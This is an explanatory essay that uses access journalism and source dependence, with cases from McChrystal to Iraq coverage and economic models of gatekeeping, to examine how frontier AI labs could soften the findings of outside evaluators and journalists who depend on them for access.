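# Access journalism and source dependence as a model of how AI labs could capture outside observers

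## What access journalism is and what capture through access means

Access journalism is reporting that is less critical of powerful sources to keep access to them. "Access" means anything useful to an observer that the observed party can grant or refuse, such as an interview, a document or a seat on an official plane. Critics of the press have mostly applied the term to coverage of politicians, generals and chief executives. The same exchange could arise with companies that build advanced AI, because many people who test, study and write about AI models rely on those companies for early access to models, free computing, invitations and briefings.

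Jamie McIntyre, CNN's senior Pentagon correspondent for 16 years, described the bargain he made for access in *The McChrystal Bombshell*, a WNYC radio segment from June 2010. When he travelled with Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, he saw things on the plane that he thought would make great stories and that gave some real insight into how Rumsfeld operated. He didn't report them, because everything on the plane was off the record and he needed officials who would talk to him "when bombs were dropping". The segment aired the week General Stanley McChrystal resigned as commander in Afghanistan. Rolling Stone had just run a profile in which Michael Hastings, a freelance reporter, quoted the general and his aides mocking members of the Obama administration. Hastings said that earlier visitors had wanted to write flattering profiles, which bring more access later. McIntyre gave much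 the same explanation, saying that a reporter who comes for one story has no future access to worry about.

McIntyre still defended the usual practice of keeping quiet about jokes and banter. It had got him into very high-level meetings, which he could not report on but which helped him judge everything else he heard. But he also thought Hastings was right to publish, because contempt for the commander-in-chief breaks military law.

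Two Politico reporters wrote that week that a beat reporter "would not risk burning bridges" by printing many of McChrystal's remarks, and Politico then deleted the line. Jay Rosen, a journalism professor at New York University, took the deletion for a cover-up in PressThink's *The Politico Opens the Kimono. And then Pretends it Never Happened* (2010). Politico's deputy managing editor replied that he had cut the passage for length and that nobody had complained to him about it. Jack Shafer, Slate's press columnist, doubted that the line was true, arguing that any beat reporter who caught McChrystal talking like that would have earned a promotion. Rosen answered that experienced beat reporters don't consider printing such remarks because they have long since learned to treat backstage talk as unusable. If Rosen is right, asking reporters whether they have ever held back a story to protect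 access will turn up few cases, even if the practice is common. His claim is also harder to test than the one Shafer disputed, because it fits a reporter who sincerely denies holding back stories for access as well as one who admits it.

### The term and its use as a charge

Writers on the press use "access journalism" in different senses. The trade magazine Editor & Publisher applies it to reporters who value landing a source more than the information the source gives them. The investigative reporter Seymour Hersh has used it for stories that pass on an allegation from unnamed officials without proving or disproving it, according to The Conversation's *How access journalism is threatening investigative journalism*. Columbia Journalism Review's *The right debate* summarizes a distinction drawn by Dean Starkman, a critic of the business press, between access reporting, which offers inside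 information from powerful institutions, and accountability reporting, which offers information about them.

Starkman's sense of the term involves no bargain. It is closer to source dependence, which means relying on a few sources for the material in one's work, whether or not anyone trades anything. Before the 2008 financial crash, ProMarket recounts, industry insiders told financial journalists that everything was fine. Talking Biz News describes a few critical stories on lending and derivatives that were lost among profiles of chief executives. Starkman wrote after the crash, when he knew which warnings had been right, but his account still shows how reporters can mislead readers without softening their stories, by faithfully reporting what mistaken sources tell them.

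People mix up the two ideas when they use "access journalism" as an accusation. Arc Digital's *Access Haberman* examines a complaint that Maggie Haberman, who covered the Trump White House for the New York Times, relied on an insider's word about Trump's finances where a business reporter would have checked whether his properties made money. That is a fair criticism of her method, but it doesn't show that she was afraid of losing a source.

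The charge is old. Fox News's *Coziness in Washington deserves chillier reception* quotes the critic Walter Karp, who wrote in Harper's that the most esteemed journalists are "the most servile", because they gain access by making themselves useful to the powerful. Rosen told Editor & Publisher that ordinary readers now make the accusation too, much as they complain of "clickbait". Working journalists resent the label. Erik Wemple, then the Washington Post's media critic, complained to the magazine that it had become "another way of dissing journalists" that people use whenever an interview seems too gentle. He added that the charge is sometimes true, and cited Fox News's coverage of the first Trump administration as an example. Joseph Lichterman of the Lenfest Institute for Journalism thought partisans often use it in bad faith.

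Calling a gentle interview access journalism requires some reason to think that the interviewer feared losing the next interview. He may instead have been gentle out of politeness or poor preparation, or because he agreed with the guest. Occasionally a journalist admits to the fear. Chuck Todd, while host of the television programme *Meet the Press*, told a comedian why interviewers sit through evasive answers: "the first time we bark, it's the last time they do the show" (Washington Examiner, *NBC's Chuck Todd explains why journalists so rarely 'bark' at politicians*).

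### Working vocabulary

A beat is a subject or institution, sometimes a single company, that one reporter covers continuously. Mark Gurman of Bloomberg, one of four single-company reporters in Columbia Journalism Review's *One Company, One Beat*, has covered Apple for nearly seventeen years. *The Information’s Woo moves to the OpenAI beat* (Roush, 2026) reported that Erin Woo of The Information, a technology news site, had taken OpenAI as her primary beat.

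Material is off the record when a reporter may hear it but may not publish it. An embargo is an agreement to hold information until a set time, such as the hour of a product launch. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids one party to reveal what the other has shown it. To protect confidential information, METR, an organisation that tests how much AI models can do on their own, gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see what the model produces (METR, *How we protect confidential information*, 2026). An observer can accept any of these restrictions and still publish everything the terms allow. McIntyre's bargain went further, since he and his colleagues "sort of informally" agreed to leave out a good deal that no explicit rule covered.

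A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. Pre-deployment evaluation is testing done before a model's release, and it is possible only if the developer provides the model. The argument for outside testing is that companies otherwise "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence said in a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, also lists independence of method as one thing outside assessment can add. An evaluator that softened its findings to stay on good terms with a lab would fail to provide the independent check that both describe.

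### Four conditions for capture

Access-driven capture is a lasting shift in what an observer publishes toward the interests of the observed party, caused by the wish to keep access. Four conditions have to hold together:

1. The observer needs something for the work.
2. The observed party controls it.
3. The observer expects criticism to put it at risk.
4. The observer's published work shifts as a result.

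Control is a matter of degree. Wemple advised reporters that no story depends entirely on one person, so a reporter who loses one source can turn to others. Where that is true, the second condition is only weakly met and the other conditions hardly matter.

The third condition concerns what observers believe, so the observed party need not threaten anyone. One visible refusal may be enough. In August 2010 the Pentagon turned down Hastings's request to accompany troops in Afghanistan. He wrote on Twitter that officials had approved the trip and then "disapproved" it, according to Medill National Security Zone. A Pentagon spokesman conceded that such refusals were "fairly rare" and added, in Otago Daily Times' *Rolling Stone writer denied permission to accompany troops*, "There is no right to embed." He said a key element of any such trip was trust that reporters would keep to the ground rules.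 Other defence reporters could take the refusal as a warning, whether or not the Pentagon meant it as one.

The fourth condition is difficult to prove, as a dispute at the magazine GQ shows. In 2007 GQ had a 7,000-word article by Joshua Green about infighting among Hillary Clinton's campaign staff. It was also preparing a cover story on Bill Clinton and wanted a seat on his flight to Africa for it. A campaign spokesman told Green's editor that the former president would be hard to persuade if the magazine ran a critical piece about his wife. GQ dropped the piece. Green said the magazine had praised his work and did not want to jeopardise the cover story. The editor, Jim Nelson, said that the article "didn't end up fully satisfying" and that he would have run a great one. Lawrence Journal-World's *Nixed magazine article on Clinton raises eyebrows* gives both versions and reports that Nelson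 had become less enthusiastic about the piece after some of its flashier details could not be confirmed.

A few months later The Atlantic published the story, which suggests that the material was sound, although Columbia Journalism Review's *Story, Resurrected* (2008) describes the published version as "pumped up with fresh reporting". So the first three conditions clearly held at GQ, but the only evidence on the fourth is two men's conflicting accounts. Even if Green was right, this was a single act of softening, and capture would require GQ to keep making the same choice.

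Softening takes several forms, of which tone is the easiest to see. Even Shafer, despite his doubts about beat reporters and burnt bridges, called a New York Times profile of an Obama aide a "beat sweetener", meaning flattery written to win access. The American Conservative's *Journalism as Sycophancy* reprints the passage. An observer can also omit findings, as McIntyre did, avoid whole topics, publish too late for the information to be useful, or never publish at all. Readers can judge a flattering profile for themselves, but they can't judge an omission they don't know about. Most of what is known about omissions comes from people who chose to talk, like McIntyre and Green.

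### Other kinds of influence

Several other pressures also produce favourable coverage, and remedies aimed at access would not address them. Bribery works through payment, advertisers through a publication's revenue, and owners through their power to hire and fire. When Caroline O'Donovan covered Amazon for the Washington Post, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos owned the paper. Any pressure from his ownership would not have depended on Amazon's willingness to talk to her, and she told Columbia Journalism Review that people inside the company were very tight-lipped. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has gone further and hired journalists to run its own media operation, according to The Nation (2026).

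Funding can come from a company's opponents as well. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reports on fellowships that placed early-career journalists at Time, Bloomberg, The Verge and elsewhere. By Semafor's account, the fellows have complete editorial independence. Any doubt about that would concern funding rather than access, since the funders have no interviews or unreleased models to withhold.

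Capture through access is hardest to distinguish from the slow adoption of a source's outlook through long contact. Jemele Hill wrote about Michigan State's football and basketball teams for six years at the Detroit Free Press, then requested a new beat because she feared she was getting "too chummy" with the people she wrote about. Columbia Journalism Review's *Who Sets the Narrative of Public Life* (2026) includes her view alongside that of the author Michael Wolff, who denies that a writer can be too close. Splinter's *Access Journalism Must Die* takes Hill's worry further and argues that politicians offer humanising anecdotes mainly to soften the journalists who hear them.

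Suppose the source could never withdraw access, whatever the reporter wrote. A reporter who had been softening stories out of fear of losing access would stop. But if Hill had stayed and grown fond of the team, she would still have written kindly about it. In practice, fear and fondness affect the same people, and guaranteed access might even make fondness a bigger problem by prolonging the contact.

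Access and payment are also harder to separate with AI labs. Compute credits, which give free or discounted use of a lab's models or computing power, are worth money, and the lab can stop them at will. They count as access here because the lab donating them is also the one being observed.

### Three hard cases

**A reporter who delays a story to check it.** In early February 2020, Donald Trump telephoned Washington Post journalist Bob Woodward and called the new coronavirus "deadly stuff," according to Woodward's book *Rage*. At the time, Trump was telling the public it was no worse than flu. The remarks came out that September, just before the book. In MPR News' *Woodward defends decision to withhold Trump's virus comments* (2020), Woodward said he was not satisfied until May that Trump's remark rested on reliable information, because Trump often said things that did not check out.

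Delaying a story to check it is not softening, provided the delay ends when the checking does. Woodward's delay continued for about four months after the checking ended. He said that by May the virus had spread nationwide, the issue had become political rather than one of public health, and he aimed to publish before the November election. His critics said he waited to sell books. Wanting to keep his access to Trump could also explain part of the delay, since their 18 conversations continued until July. But no evidence establishes that motive, and Mediaite's *Bob Woodward Pushes Back on Criticism Over His Withholding Damning Covid Revelations* reports that he had signed no embargo with the White House. The delay favoured Trump while it lasted, so it was softening in effect, though its cause is unproven and what Woodward finally published was very damaging.

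An evaluator could sign a confidentiality agreement and still publish every important finding. The nearest real example is METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR worked under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the published text. METR (2026) states that the two sides informally understood the review to cover confidentiality and intellectual property, and that METR changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone because of it. After METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed what was removed from that report: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI.

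By METR's account, the fourth condition is not met, so this is not capture. An evaluator can agree to keep technical details secret as a term of the work without biasing its judgements. But the first two conditions are fully met. METR acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Readers also have only METR's word that nothing important was left out. That word deserves some weight because METR volunteers its own weak points. It also wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good relationships with companies had affected some judgement calls, including how hard it resisted redactions.

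When the Boston Globe's Spotlight team investigated sexual abuse in the Catholic Church, the cardinal of Boston refused to meet the reporters and said he had no interest in seeing their questions. They worked from survivors, lawyers and court records, and won a Pulitzer Prize. Because they needed nothing from the cardinal, he could not use access to influence their reporting. One of the reporters, Michael Rezendes, says in Columbia Journalism Review's *Access Isn’t Everything* (2026) that investigative journalism has "almost nothing to do with access journalism".

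A critic without access can still be captured this way if he hopes to get it. Writers use beat sweeteners, for example, to seek access they lack. Lacking access doesn't make a critic accurate either, because if his subjects won't answer him, he has to find his mistakes without their help. Jesse Eisinger of ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, told the magazine that high officials often assume his reporters have already made up their minds. But he said that subjects who do respond to well-documented findings may add context or correct mistakes.

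Among observers of AI, third-party evaluators such as METR most clearly need access, because they cannot test an unreleased model without its developer. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which labs measure model use. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports. Twelve came from partnerships with developers, and the other three, all on DeepSeek or Qwen models from Chinese developers, had no company involvement. The idea may also apply to academic researchers who run their experiments on compute credits and to journalists who cover a frontier lab, as Woo now does. It could extend to reviewers, newsletter writers and podcast hosts who receive models before release or invitations to briefings, and who often have no editor who could move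 them to another beat.

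## How newsrooms come to depend on official sources

A reporter can come to depend on officials because he has to file by evening and they are the easiest people to reach who have the information. This can happen even if he wants no favours from them and has no fear of losing access.

In *Deciding What's News* (1979), the sociologist Herbert Gans described how this dependence builds up. He watched journalists at NBC, CBS, Newsweek and Time choose and produce stories between 1965 and 1969, and returned in 1975. He spent about thirty days in each television studio and visited the magazines almost daily for three months or more. He asked journalists to explain what he had seen them do, a method suited to studying habits they may no longer notice. He found that they chose sources above all for efficiency, seeking the most usable information from the fewest people in the least time.

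### Deadlines, beats, authority and checking

Deadlines affect general assignment reporters most, because they cover whatever comes up. They start out knowing little about the subject, and Gans found they almost never had time to read background material. So they go to whoever is in charge, because an official can speak for a whole agency and is used to questions from strangers. Ordinary people take longer to find. One network reporter had to make a film about the unemployed, but she was reluctant to approach people on street corners, and the local unemployment office would not give her names. After a week she had found nobody. Then a colleague told her about a letter from an unemployed viewer. The letter mentioned a congressman, who gave her the names.

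The same pressure leads reporters to cover plans for a policy more than its results. A reporter can learn about a new programme from the official who announces it, but would have to interview many people to find out later whether it worked.

News organisations also place reporters inside institutions, on beats such as the White House or the Pentagon. Beat reporters in Washington virtually live in the agencies they cover, Gans wrote. They pick up inside information that a general reporter would never hear, but they have little contact with the agency's opponents, and in the quieter agencies they come to identify with their sources almost without noticing. (A beat also gives officials something to withhold, which matters once they start trading access for coverage.)

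Newspapers' reliance on regular sources is easiest to see after reporters leave a story. In 1969 an oil well blew out off Santa Barbara, California, and newspapers from outside the state sent reporters to cover the spill. When it had dwindled to a steady trickle, the reporters went home and their papers returned to their usual sources on oil, the federal government and the national oil companies. According to research by Harvey Molotch and Marilyn Lester that Gans recounts, the papers from then on reported only those sources' claims that the spill was no longer a problem. Residents who wanted a permanent clean-up got no national publicity, and this happened without anyone needing to threaten or reward a reporter.

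Official statements also carry authority. The journalists Gans studied assumed that people in responsible positions were more trustworthy, partly because they could not risk lying openly. An official source also protects the reporter. If a story causes trouble, he can tell his superiors that he relied on the responsible official. Reporters who are closest to senior officials gain some of this authority themselves. Long before the Tet offensive of early 1968, many correspondents in Saigon doubted that the United States could win the Vietnam War. Their editors in New York gave more weight to senior colleagues in Washington, who passed on the government's view. The editors thought the Saigon staff were too inexperienced and too close to the bloodshed to judge the war as a whole.

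Finally, contradicting an official is much harder than quoting one. Once a reporter has attributed a claim to a source, journalists consider his duty done and leave readers to decide whether to believe it. A magazine writer told Gans, "we don't deal in facts but in attributed opinions." A story that criticises a powerful source needs solid evidence, because the source will complain to the reporter's bosses. An investigation can take a reporter away from other work for months and still produce nothing. Critics outside the newsroom face the same difficulty. The American military put out so many body counts and reports of progress in Vietnam that the anti-war movement could rebut only a fraction of them, even when it had convincing evidence.

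Cuts to newsrooms make checking even harder. The Pew Research Center followed six running stories through Baltimore's local media and found that government officials, led by the police, initiated 62% of the coverage, while the press initiated 15%. Press releases often appeared word for word.

### How much of the news comes from officials

For *Reporters and Officials* (1973), the political scientist Leon Sigal measured this dependence at the New York Times and the Washington Post, which both had the money to gather news however they liked. He examined front-page stories and recorded whether each piece of information had arrived through a routine, informal or enterprise channel. Shoemaker and Reese give his results in *Mediating the Message* (1996). Routine channels were official proceedings, press releases, press conferences and planned events such as speeches. Informal channels included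 background briefings, leaks and other news organisations' reports. In enterprise channels, the reporter took the initiative, through interviews, research or witnessing an unplanned event.

| Channel | All channels in front-page stories | Main channel in stories from Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 58.2% | 72% |
| Informal | 15.7% | 20% |
| Enterprise | 25.8% | 8% |

Interviews accounted for 23.7 of the 25.8 points for enterprise, leaving about two points for everything else reporters did on their own initiative, including reading documents and seeing things for themselves. Nearly four-fifths of the sources Sigal counted were officials of American or foreign governments.

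Government's share of news sources varies by study. In a table of front-page sources in the University of Oregon's *Introduction to US Politics*, government makes up 54% of sources in stories by Times and Post staff and 48% in stories by local newspapers' staff. The local reporters drew on state and local government twice as often as on the federal government.

Officials disagree with one another, so these counts don't show that the news was one-sided. A newspaper that quoted only the president and his opponents in Congress could still print a fierce argument, but its range of opinion would depend on how much they were arguing at the time.

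### The indexing hypothesis

Lance Bennett, in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), hypothesized that journalists "index" the range of views in news and editorials to the range that officials express in mainstream government debate. While officials disagree, outside critics who share one side's views also get coverage. When officials stop arguing, coverage of those critics fades, even if the public has not changed its mind.

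Bennett, also a political scientist, drew partly on a breakfast meeting with Tom Brokaw, then anchor of NBC's evening news. Bennett complained that the networks had almost stopped covering El Salvador after its 1984 election, once Congress had agreed to support the new president. Brokaw asked him what the media were supposed to do after Congress fell silent.

Bennett tested the hypothesis on the dispute over Nicaragua. From 1983 the Reagan administration pressed Congress to fund the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. A majority in the House of Representatives resisted military aid for about three years. In the spring of 1986 the president and paid advertisements in selected districts accused vulnerable members of being soft on communism, and that June the House gave in. Public opposition to the policy had stayed steady, averaging almost 60% in one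 series of polls. Press criticism should therefore have continued if journalists were following the public or their own judgement, and collapsed if they were following Congress.

For Bennett's study, two coders read the New York Times Index's summaries of 1,860 news articles and 288 editorials and opinion pieces published between January 1983 and mid-October 1986. They noted each opinion on contra policy, who held it and which side it favoured. American officials and government bodies supplied 604 of the 889 opinions in the news articles, and domestic voices outside government supplied 139. Bennett divided the years into 17 periods and compared the official opposition reported in the news pages with opposition on the opinion pages. The two tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.63 or 0.76 depending on how he measured opinion-page opposition (1 would be a perfect match).

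Opposition from Congress also dropped, from 19% of all opinion to 5%, in the period that ended with the House vote, and opposition on the opinion pages fell to the bottom of its earlier range. Three of the paper's four regular columnists kept attacking the policy throughout, so the decline there came from the paper's editorials and the outside writers it invited.

The study's weak point is that Bennett measured disagreement among officials from the Times's own news pages. If its editors had lost interest in opponents of the aid, they would have quoted fewer critics in Congress and published fewer critical columns, so both measures would have fallen regardless of how much opposition remained in Congress. The vote suggests that something like this may have happened. The House approved the aid by only 221 votes to 209, so nearly half its members were still opposed when congressional opposition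 had almost vanished from the paper.

Bennett expected journalists to listen to officials who were likely to affect the outcome and to pass over isolated dissenters. That is a partial answer, but 209 members are hardly isolated. His figures suggest that the Times's coverage tracked which side was winning more closely than how much officials disagreed. These two explanations of coverage lead to different predictions whenever a large minority is losing. He also studied only one newspaper and one issue, and he wrote that a single case was a long way from a general theory.

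### Coverage of Iraqi weapons

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, senior US officials said that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Some intelligence analysts and scientists in the government doubted parts of that case, but they did not hold press conferences, and much of the disagreement stayed out of public view.

On 8 September 2002 the New York Times reported on its front page that Iraq had tried to buy thousands of aluminium tubes, which American officials believed were meant for enriching uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were better suited to rockets. Five days later the Times mentioned a dispute among the agencies, deep in an article on an inside page. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no active nuclear programme.

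The New York Times's editors admitted in a note to readers on 26 May 2004 that some of the paper's Iraq coverage had not been rigorous enough. The paper had relied on Iraqi exiles and defectors who wanted Saddam overthrown, and American officials who favoured intervention had often confirmed what the exiles said. The editors added that colleagues who should have pressed reporters to be more sceptical were perhaps too intent on rushing scoops into the paper.

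Those confirmations show how ordinary checking can fail. Gans found that reporters with a controversial or doubtful claim had to get proof from at least two independent sources. An exile and a government official could seem to meet that requirement without being independent, because officials later acknowledged that they too had sometimes fallen for the exiles' misinformation. A reporter who asked an official to confirm an exile's claim could therefore hear the same mistake twice.

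Judith Miller, who shared the byline on the tubes story, told the journalist Michael Massing for the New York Review of Books in 2004 that her job was to tell readers what the government thought about Iraq's arsenal, not to assess the intelligence herself. In the 1980s, an ABC News executive had similarly defended a slanted report on Central America to Bennett by saying that it accurately described the government's analysis. Both were describing what they took to be responsible journalism, not admitting to a favour.

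The Washington bureau of Knight Ridder, a chain of about thirty newspapers, reported the doubts at the time. Two days before the tubes story, bureau reporter Jonathan Landay wrote that officials with access to secret intelligence had seen no alarming increase in the threat from Iraq. In October, he and his colleagues reported that some military officers, intelligence professionals and diplomats thought the administration was exaggerating its evidence. John Walcott, who ran the bureau, later explained that it had relied less on political appointees and more on lower-ranking career staff. Knight Ridder owned no newspaper in Washington or New York, so the most senior officials had less reason to court its reporters.

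The comparison shows that a reporter could find the doubts before the war, so the Times was not reporting the only account available. It can't show that the rank of the sources made the difference, because the two newsrooms also had different reporters and editors and attached different prestige to a scoop. People also chose this pair after learning which newsroom had been right. A fair test would follow many stories selected before anyone knew how they would turn out, since lower-ranking officials can be wrong too.

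Knight Ridder's reporters also relied mostly on people who worked for the government, whom Sigal's method would have counted as officials. The bureau differed from other newsrooms in which officials it talked to, and a count like Sigal's would not show that difference.

### Reporters who travelled with the troops

During the invasion, several hundred journalists lived and travelled with military units, an arrangement the Pentagon called embedding. They depended on their sources for food, transport and physical safety as well as information. Three studies compared the resulting coverage using different measures.

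Michael Pfau and colleagues (2004) studied coverage of the first days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq in the New York Times, Washington Post, Los Angeles Times and Chicago Tribune. They compared embedded reporting with other reporting on the invasion, and with coverage of the opening days of the 1991 Gulf War and the 2001 war in Afghanistan. Embedded reporters wrote more favourably about the military and individual soldiers, and wrote more about single incidents and less about the wider war.

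Sean Aday, Steven Livingston and Maeve Hebert (2005) rated the tone of 1,820 television stories from five American networks and the Arab channel Al Jazeera, and assessed the overall picture of the war each network gave. Most stories were neutral in tone, with Fox News the clearest exception among the American networks. But the American networks showed little of the war's bloodshed and gave little time to dissent, so viewers could get a sanitised picture even from neutral stories.

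Andrew Lindner (2009) compared whom reporters quoted and what they covered in 742 articles from the first six weeks of the Iraq War. The 156 print journalists who wrote them were embedded with troops, based in Baghdad or moving around independently. Embedded reporters relied heavily on soldiers as sources and wrote much more about the troops' experience than about the war's effects on Iraqis. Reporters in Baghdad gave far more attention to civilian deaths and damage.

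Pfau's team found that embedded reporters' coverage was warmer in tone, while Aday's team found mostly neutral coverage. These results are compatible because Pfau's team compared groups of newspaper stories and Aday's team rated television stories individually. One group can be somewhat warmer than another even when most stories in both are close to neutral. Reporters also weren't assigned to units at random, so part of the difference in tone could come from the kind of journalist who embeds, or from events they saw, such as a unit's quick advance, which is good news however the reporter feels about the soldiers.

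Lindner's result doesn't require any change in reporters' attitudes. A reporter with an artillery battery sees the guns fire but not where the shells land, so he could be hostile to the army and still report no civilian deaths. An editor can make up for that by putting another reporter in Baghdad, as several large news organisations did. But if the first reporter has grown fond of the soldiers who protect him, adding a second reporter won't make the first one's stories any less favourable to them.

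## How access is traded for favourable coverage

The reporter with the artillery battery depended on soldiers but did not necessarily trade anything with them. A source and a reporter can trade when the source can read the reporter's published work before deciding whether to talk to him again. Economists model this as a repeated game, in which the same parties keep meeting and each acts partly on what he expects the other to do next time.

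### The price of one critical story

The following illustration comes from no published model, and its numbers are invented. Access to a source is worth V to a reporter in every period, measured in whatever he cares about, such as stories, readers or standing with his editor. He has a critical story that would bring him a one-time gain B. If he publishes it, there is a probability q that the source cuts him off for good from the next period on. He values a benefit in the next period at a fraction δ of the same benefit today, a benefit in the period after that at δ², and so on. Losing access for good therefore costs him δV + δ²V + δ³V and so on, which adds up to δV/(1−δ). Since that happens only with probability q, he publishes only if

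B ≥ qδV/(1−δ).

With V = 10, δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the threshold is 45. He would hold back a story worth 40 to him, even though that is four times what access brings him in any one period.

The threshold falls to 9 if he puts the risk of losing access at 0.1, or if q stays at 0.5 but another source could supply most of the same material, so that he would lose only 2 per period without this one. Some access is worth little. Talking Biz News' *Playing favorites and what that means* describes leaks from companies as a reward for "all the lunches and cold-calls", but adds that rival outlets now match a story so fast that the advantage is temporary. A source can also make access more valuable by closing off the alternatives. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the Trump administration has drafted a non-disclosure agreement that would forbid federal workers to share "confidential government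 information". If the agreement silenced federal workers, reporters would have more to lose by offending the officials who were still allowed to talk.

The discount δ reflects the reporter's chance of staying on the beat as well as patience, because a reporter who may soon change beats has less reason to care about future access. With δ at 0.5, the threshold drops from 45 to 5. For someone like Michael Hastings, who came for one story, the threshold is close to zero. A shorter punishment also lowers the threshold, from 45 to about 12 if the source would restore access after three periods.

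The probability q is the reporter's own estimate, so it can rise without any threat, as it may have for defence reporters after the Pentagon turned Hastings down. An explicit threat would be risky for the source, since the reporter could publish it. Jake Tapper of CNN interviewed Donald Trump in 2016, and Trump never gave him another interview. Dame Magazine's *The Fourth Estate* (2022) reports, citing a CNN source, that only months later did someone close to Trump tell Tapper he would not get another.

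If fear of punishment leads every reporter to soften their stories, the source never has to deny anyone access, and an outsider who counts refusals will find none. A low count could therefore mean that sources tolerate criticism or that reporters have stopped criticising them.

### Eraslan and Özertürk's model of gatekeeping

The illustration doesn't explain why a politician would cut off a critic, or why he would let any reporter in. The economists Hülya Eraslan and Saltuk Özertürk tried to explain both in *Information Gatekeeping, Access Control and Media Bias* (2016), which sets out a preliminary version of a model with an incumbent politician, a challenger, a journalist and a large number of citizens. The model runs for two periods, each ending in an election.

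Citizens want a politician who is competent on the issue that dominates the election, which might be health care one year and the economy the next. At the start, nobody, including the incumbent, knows whether the incumbent is competent on that issue. The journalist is one of three types, and only she knows which. All three report good news truthfully. When the news about the incumbent is bad, an honest journalist always reports it, a corrupt one always hides it, and a strategic one does whatever brings her the largest audience over the two periods.

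Each period goes as follows:

1. The incumbent grants or refuses access.
2. If he grants it, he and the journalist both learn in their interviews whether he is competent, and she decides what to report.
3. Citizens see that she has access and decide whether following her is worth the trouble. They want accurate news because it helps them with decisions of their own, such as investments.
4. Citizens see a rough public sign of the incumbent's competence, such as how the economy is doing. It is right more often than not.
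5. The journalist's report becomes generally known, and citizens vote.

Giving a journalist access is useful to the incumbent only if it improves his chance of winning. To illustrate when it does, suppose, using invented numbers, that he has a 40% chance of being competent and the public sign is right 60% of the time. Suppose also that he and the voters agree on how likely the journalist is to hide bad news.

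| Incumbent's choice | His chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Refuse access | 48% |
| Admit a journalist who never hides bad news | 40% |
| Admit a journalist with a 35% chance of hiding it | 61% |
| Admit a journalist with an 80% chance of hiding it | 43% |

If a politician refuses access, he wins whenever the public sign is good, which happens 48% of the time. Giving access to a journalist known to be honest lowers his chances, because he then wins only if he is competent. Giving access to a journalist who might hide bad news helps him, because she sometimes covers up his incompetence and voters still believe her.

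Eraslan and Özertürk's credibility condition rules out the last row of the table, because favourable coverage is worth having only while the public believes the outlet. When voters think the journalist is very likely to hide bad news, they stop believing a good report that the public sign contradicts. The incumbent then needs both a good report and a good sign, so he would do better to refuse access and rely on the sign alone. If the public sign is right with probability μ, voters will believe a good report over a bad sign only if they put the chance that the journalist hid bad news at (1−μ)/μ or less. That limit falls from 67% when the sign is right 60% of the time to 11% when it is right 90% of the time, so voters tolerate less bias when they can find out more for themselves.

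A journalist therefore gets access only if the public thinks her honest enough and the incumbent thinks her corrupt enough. They begin with the same opinion of her, but their opinions diverge once she hides something. Suppose everyone initially puts the chance that she is corrupt at 15%, strategic at 20% and honest at 65%. The incumbent is incompetent, and she reports that he is competent. He now knows that she isn't honest, and his estimate that she is corrupt rises to 43%. Voters saw only a good report and an unreliable sign, so their estimate rises to 22% if the sign was good and 27% if it was bad. A competent incumbent would have learned nothing about her, but with these numbers he would renew her access too. Voters therefore can't conclude from the renewal that she hid anything.

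Eraslan and Özertürk call this a double reputation equilibrium, a stable outcome in which the journalist has one reputation with the politician and another with the public. The strategic journalist suppresses bad news in the first period to keep her access for the second. In the second period she has no future access to protect, so she reports truthfully, as the reporter in the earlier illustration would if δ were zero, and gets a larger audience.

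This outcome requires that, at the outset, voters have a good deal of trust in journalists and politicians have some suspicion that journalists can be corrupted. The public must also have few other ways to learn the truth, and the politician must be more likely to be incompetent than competent.

In this model, the incumbent cuts off a journalist who publishes bad news because she has shown that she isn't corrupt and will probably tell the truth about him, not because he is angry or wants to deter other critics. She can't count on a reward from the challenger who wins because of her story, either. He is also more likely to be incompetent than competent, so he has no use for an honest journalist.

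### Competence and access

The calculation changes when the incumbent is probably competent. Suppose his chance of being competent is 60% and the public sign is still right 60% of the time. He wins 52% of the time if he grants no access and 60% of the time if he admits an honest journalist. He would admit her even if he were sure she was honest, so she gains nothing by hiding bad news. In *Information Gatekeeping and Media Bias* (2018), a later version of the paper, Eraslan and Özertürk conclude that outlets get more access as incumbents become more competent on the issues the public is watching. They also find that when politicians trade access for coverage, the trade helps incompetent incumbents win.

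Close access is therefore weak evidence of a bargain, because the politician may simply have expected to look good. The model predicts that reporters will soften their coverage when the subject probably has something to hide and outsiders can't easily check the facts, which is also when readers most need their reporting.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that the incumbent decides about access before he knows whether he is competent. Real officials often know about their failures before any reporter does. An official who knew the news was bad could refuse all interviews, and voters could treat the refusal as a warning. In the model, voters learn nothing from a refusal, because the incumbent chooses without knowing his own competence. If real voters become suspicious when a politician refuses interviews, he has another reason to give reporters access, including some he doesn't trust.

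### Evidence on the credibility condition

Share prices can show whether audiences discount news from an outlet they suspect of bias. In 2007 News Corporation bought Dow Jones, which runs a newswire that investors follow. Luo, Manconi and Massa (2026), in *Political Affiliation and Media Distrust*, found that after the purchase, share prices reacted less than before to favourable Dow Jones stories about Republican-aligned companies and to unfavourable ones about Democrat-aligned companies. Investors seem to have trusted the newswire less when its stories suited what they took to be its new owner's politics.

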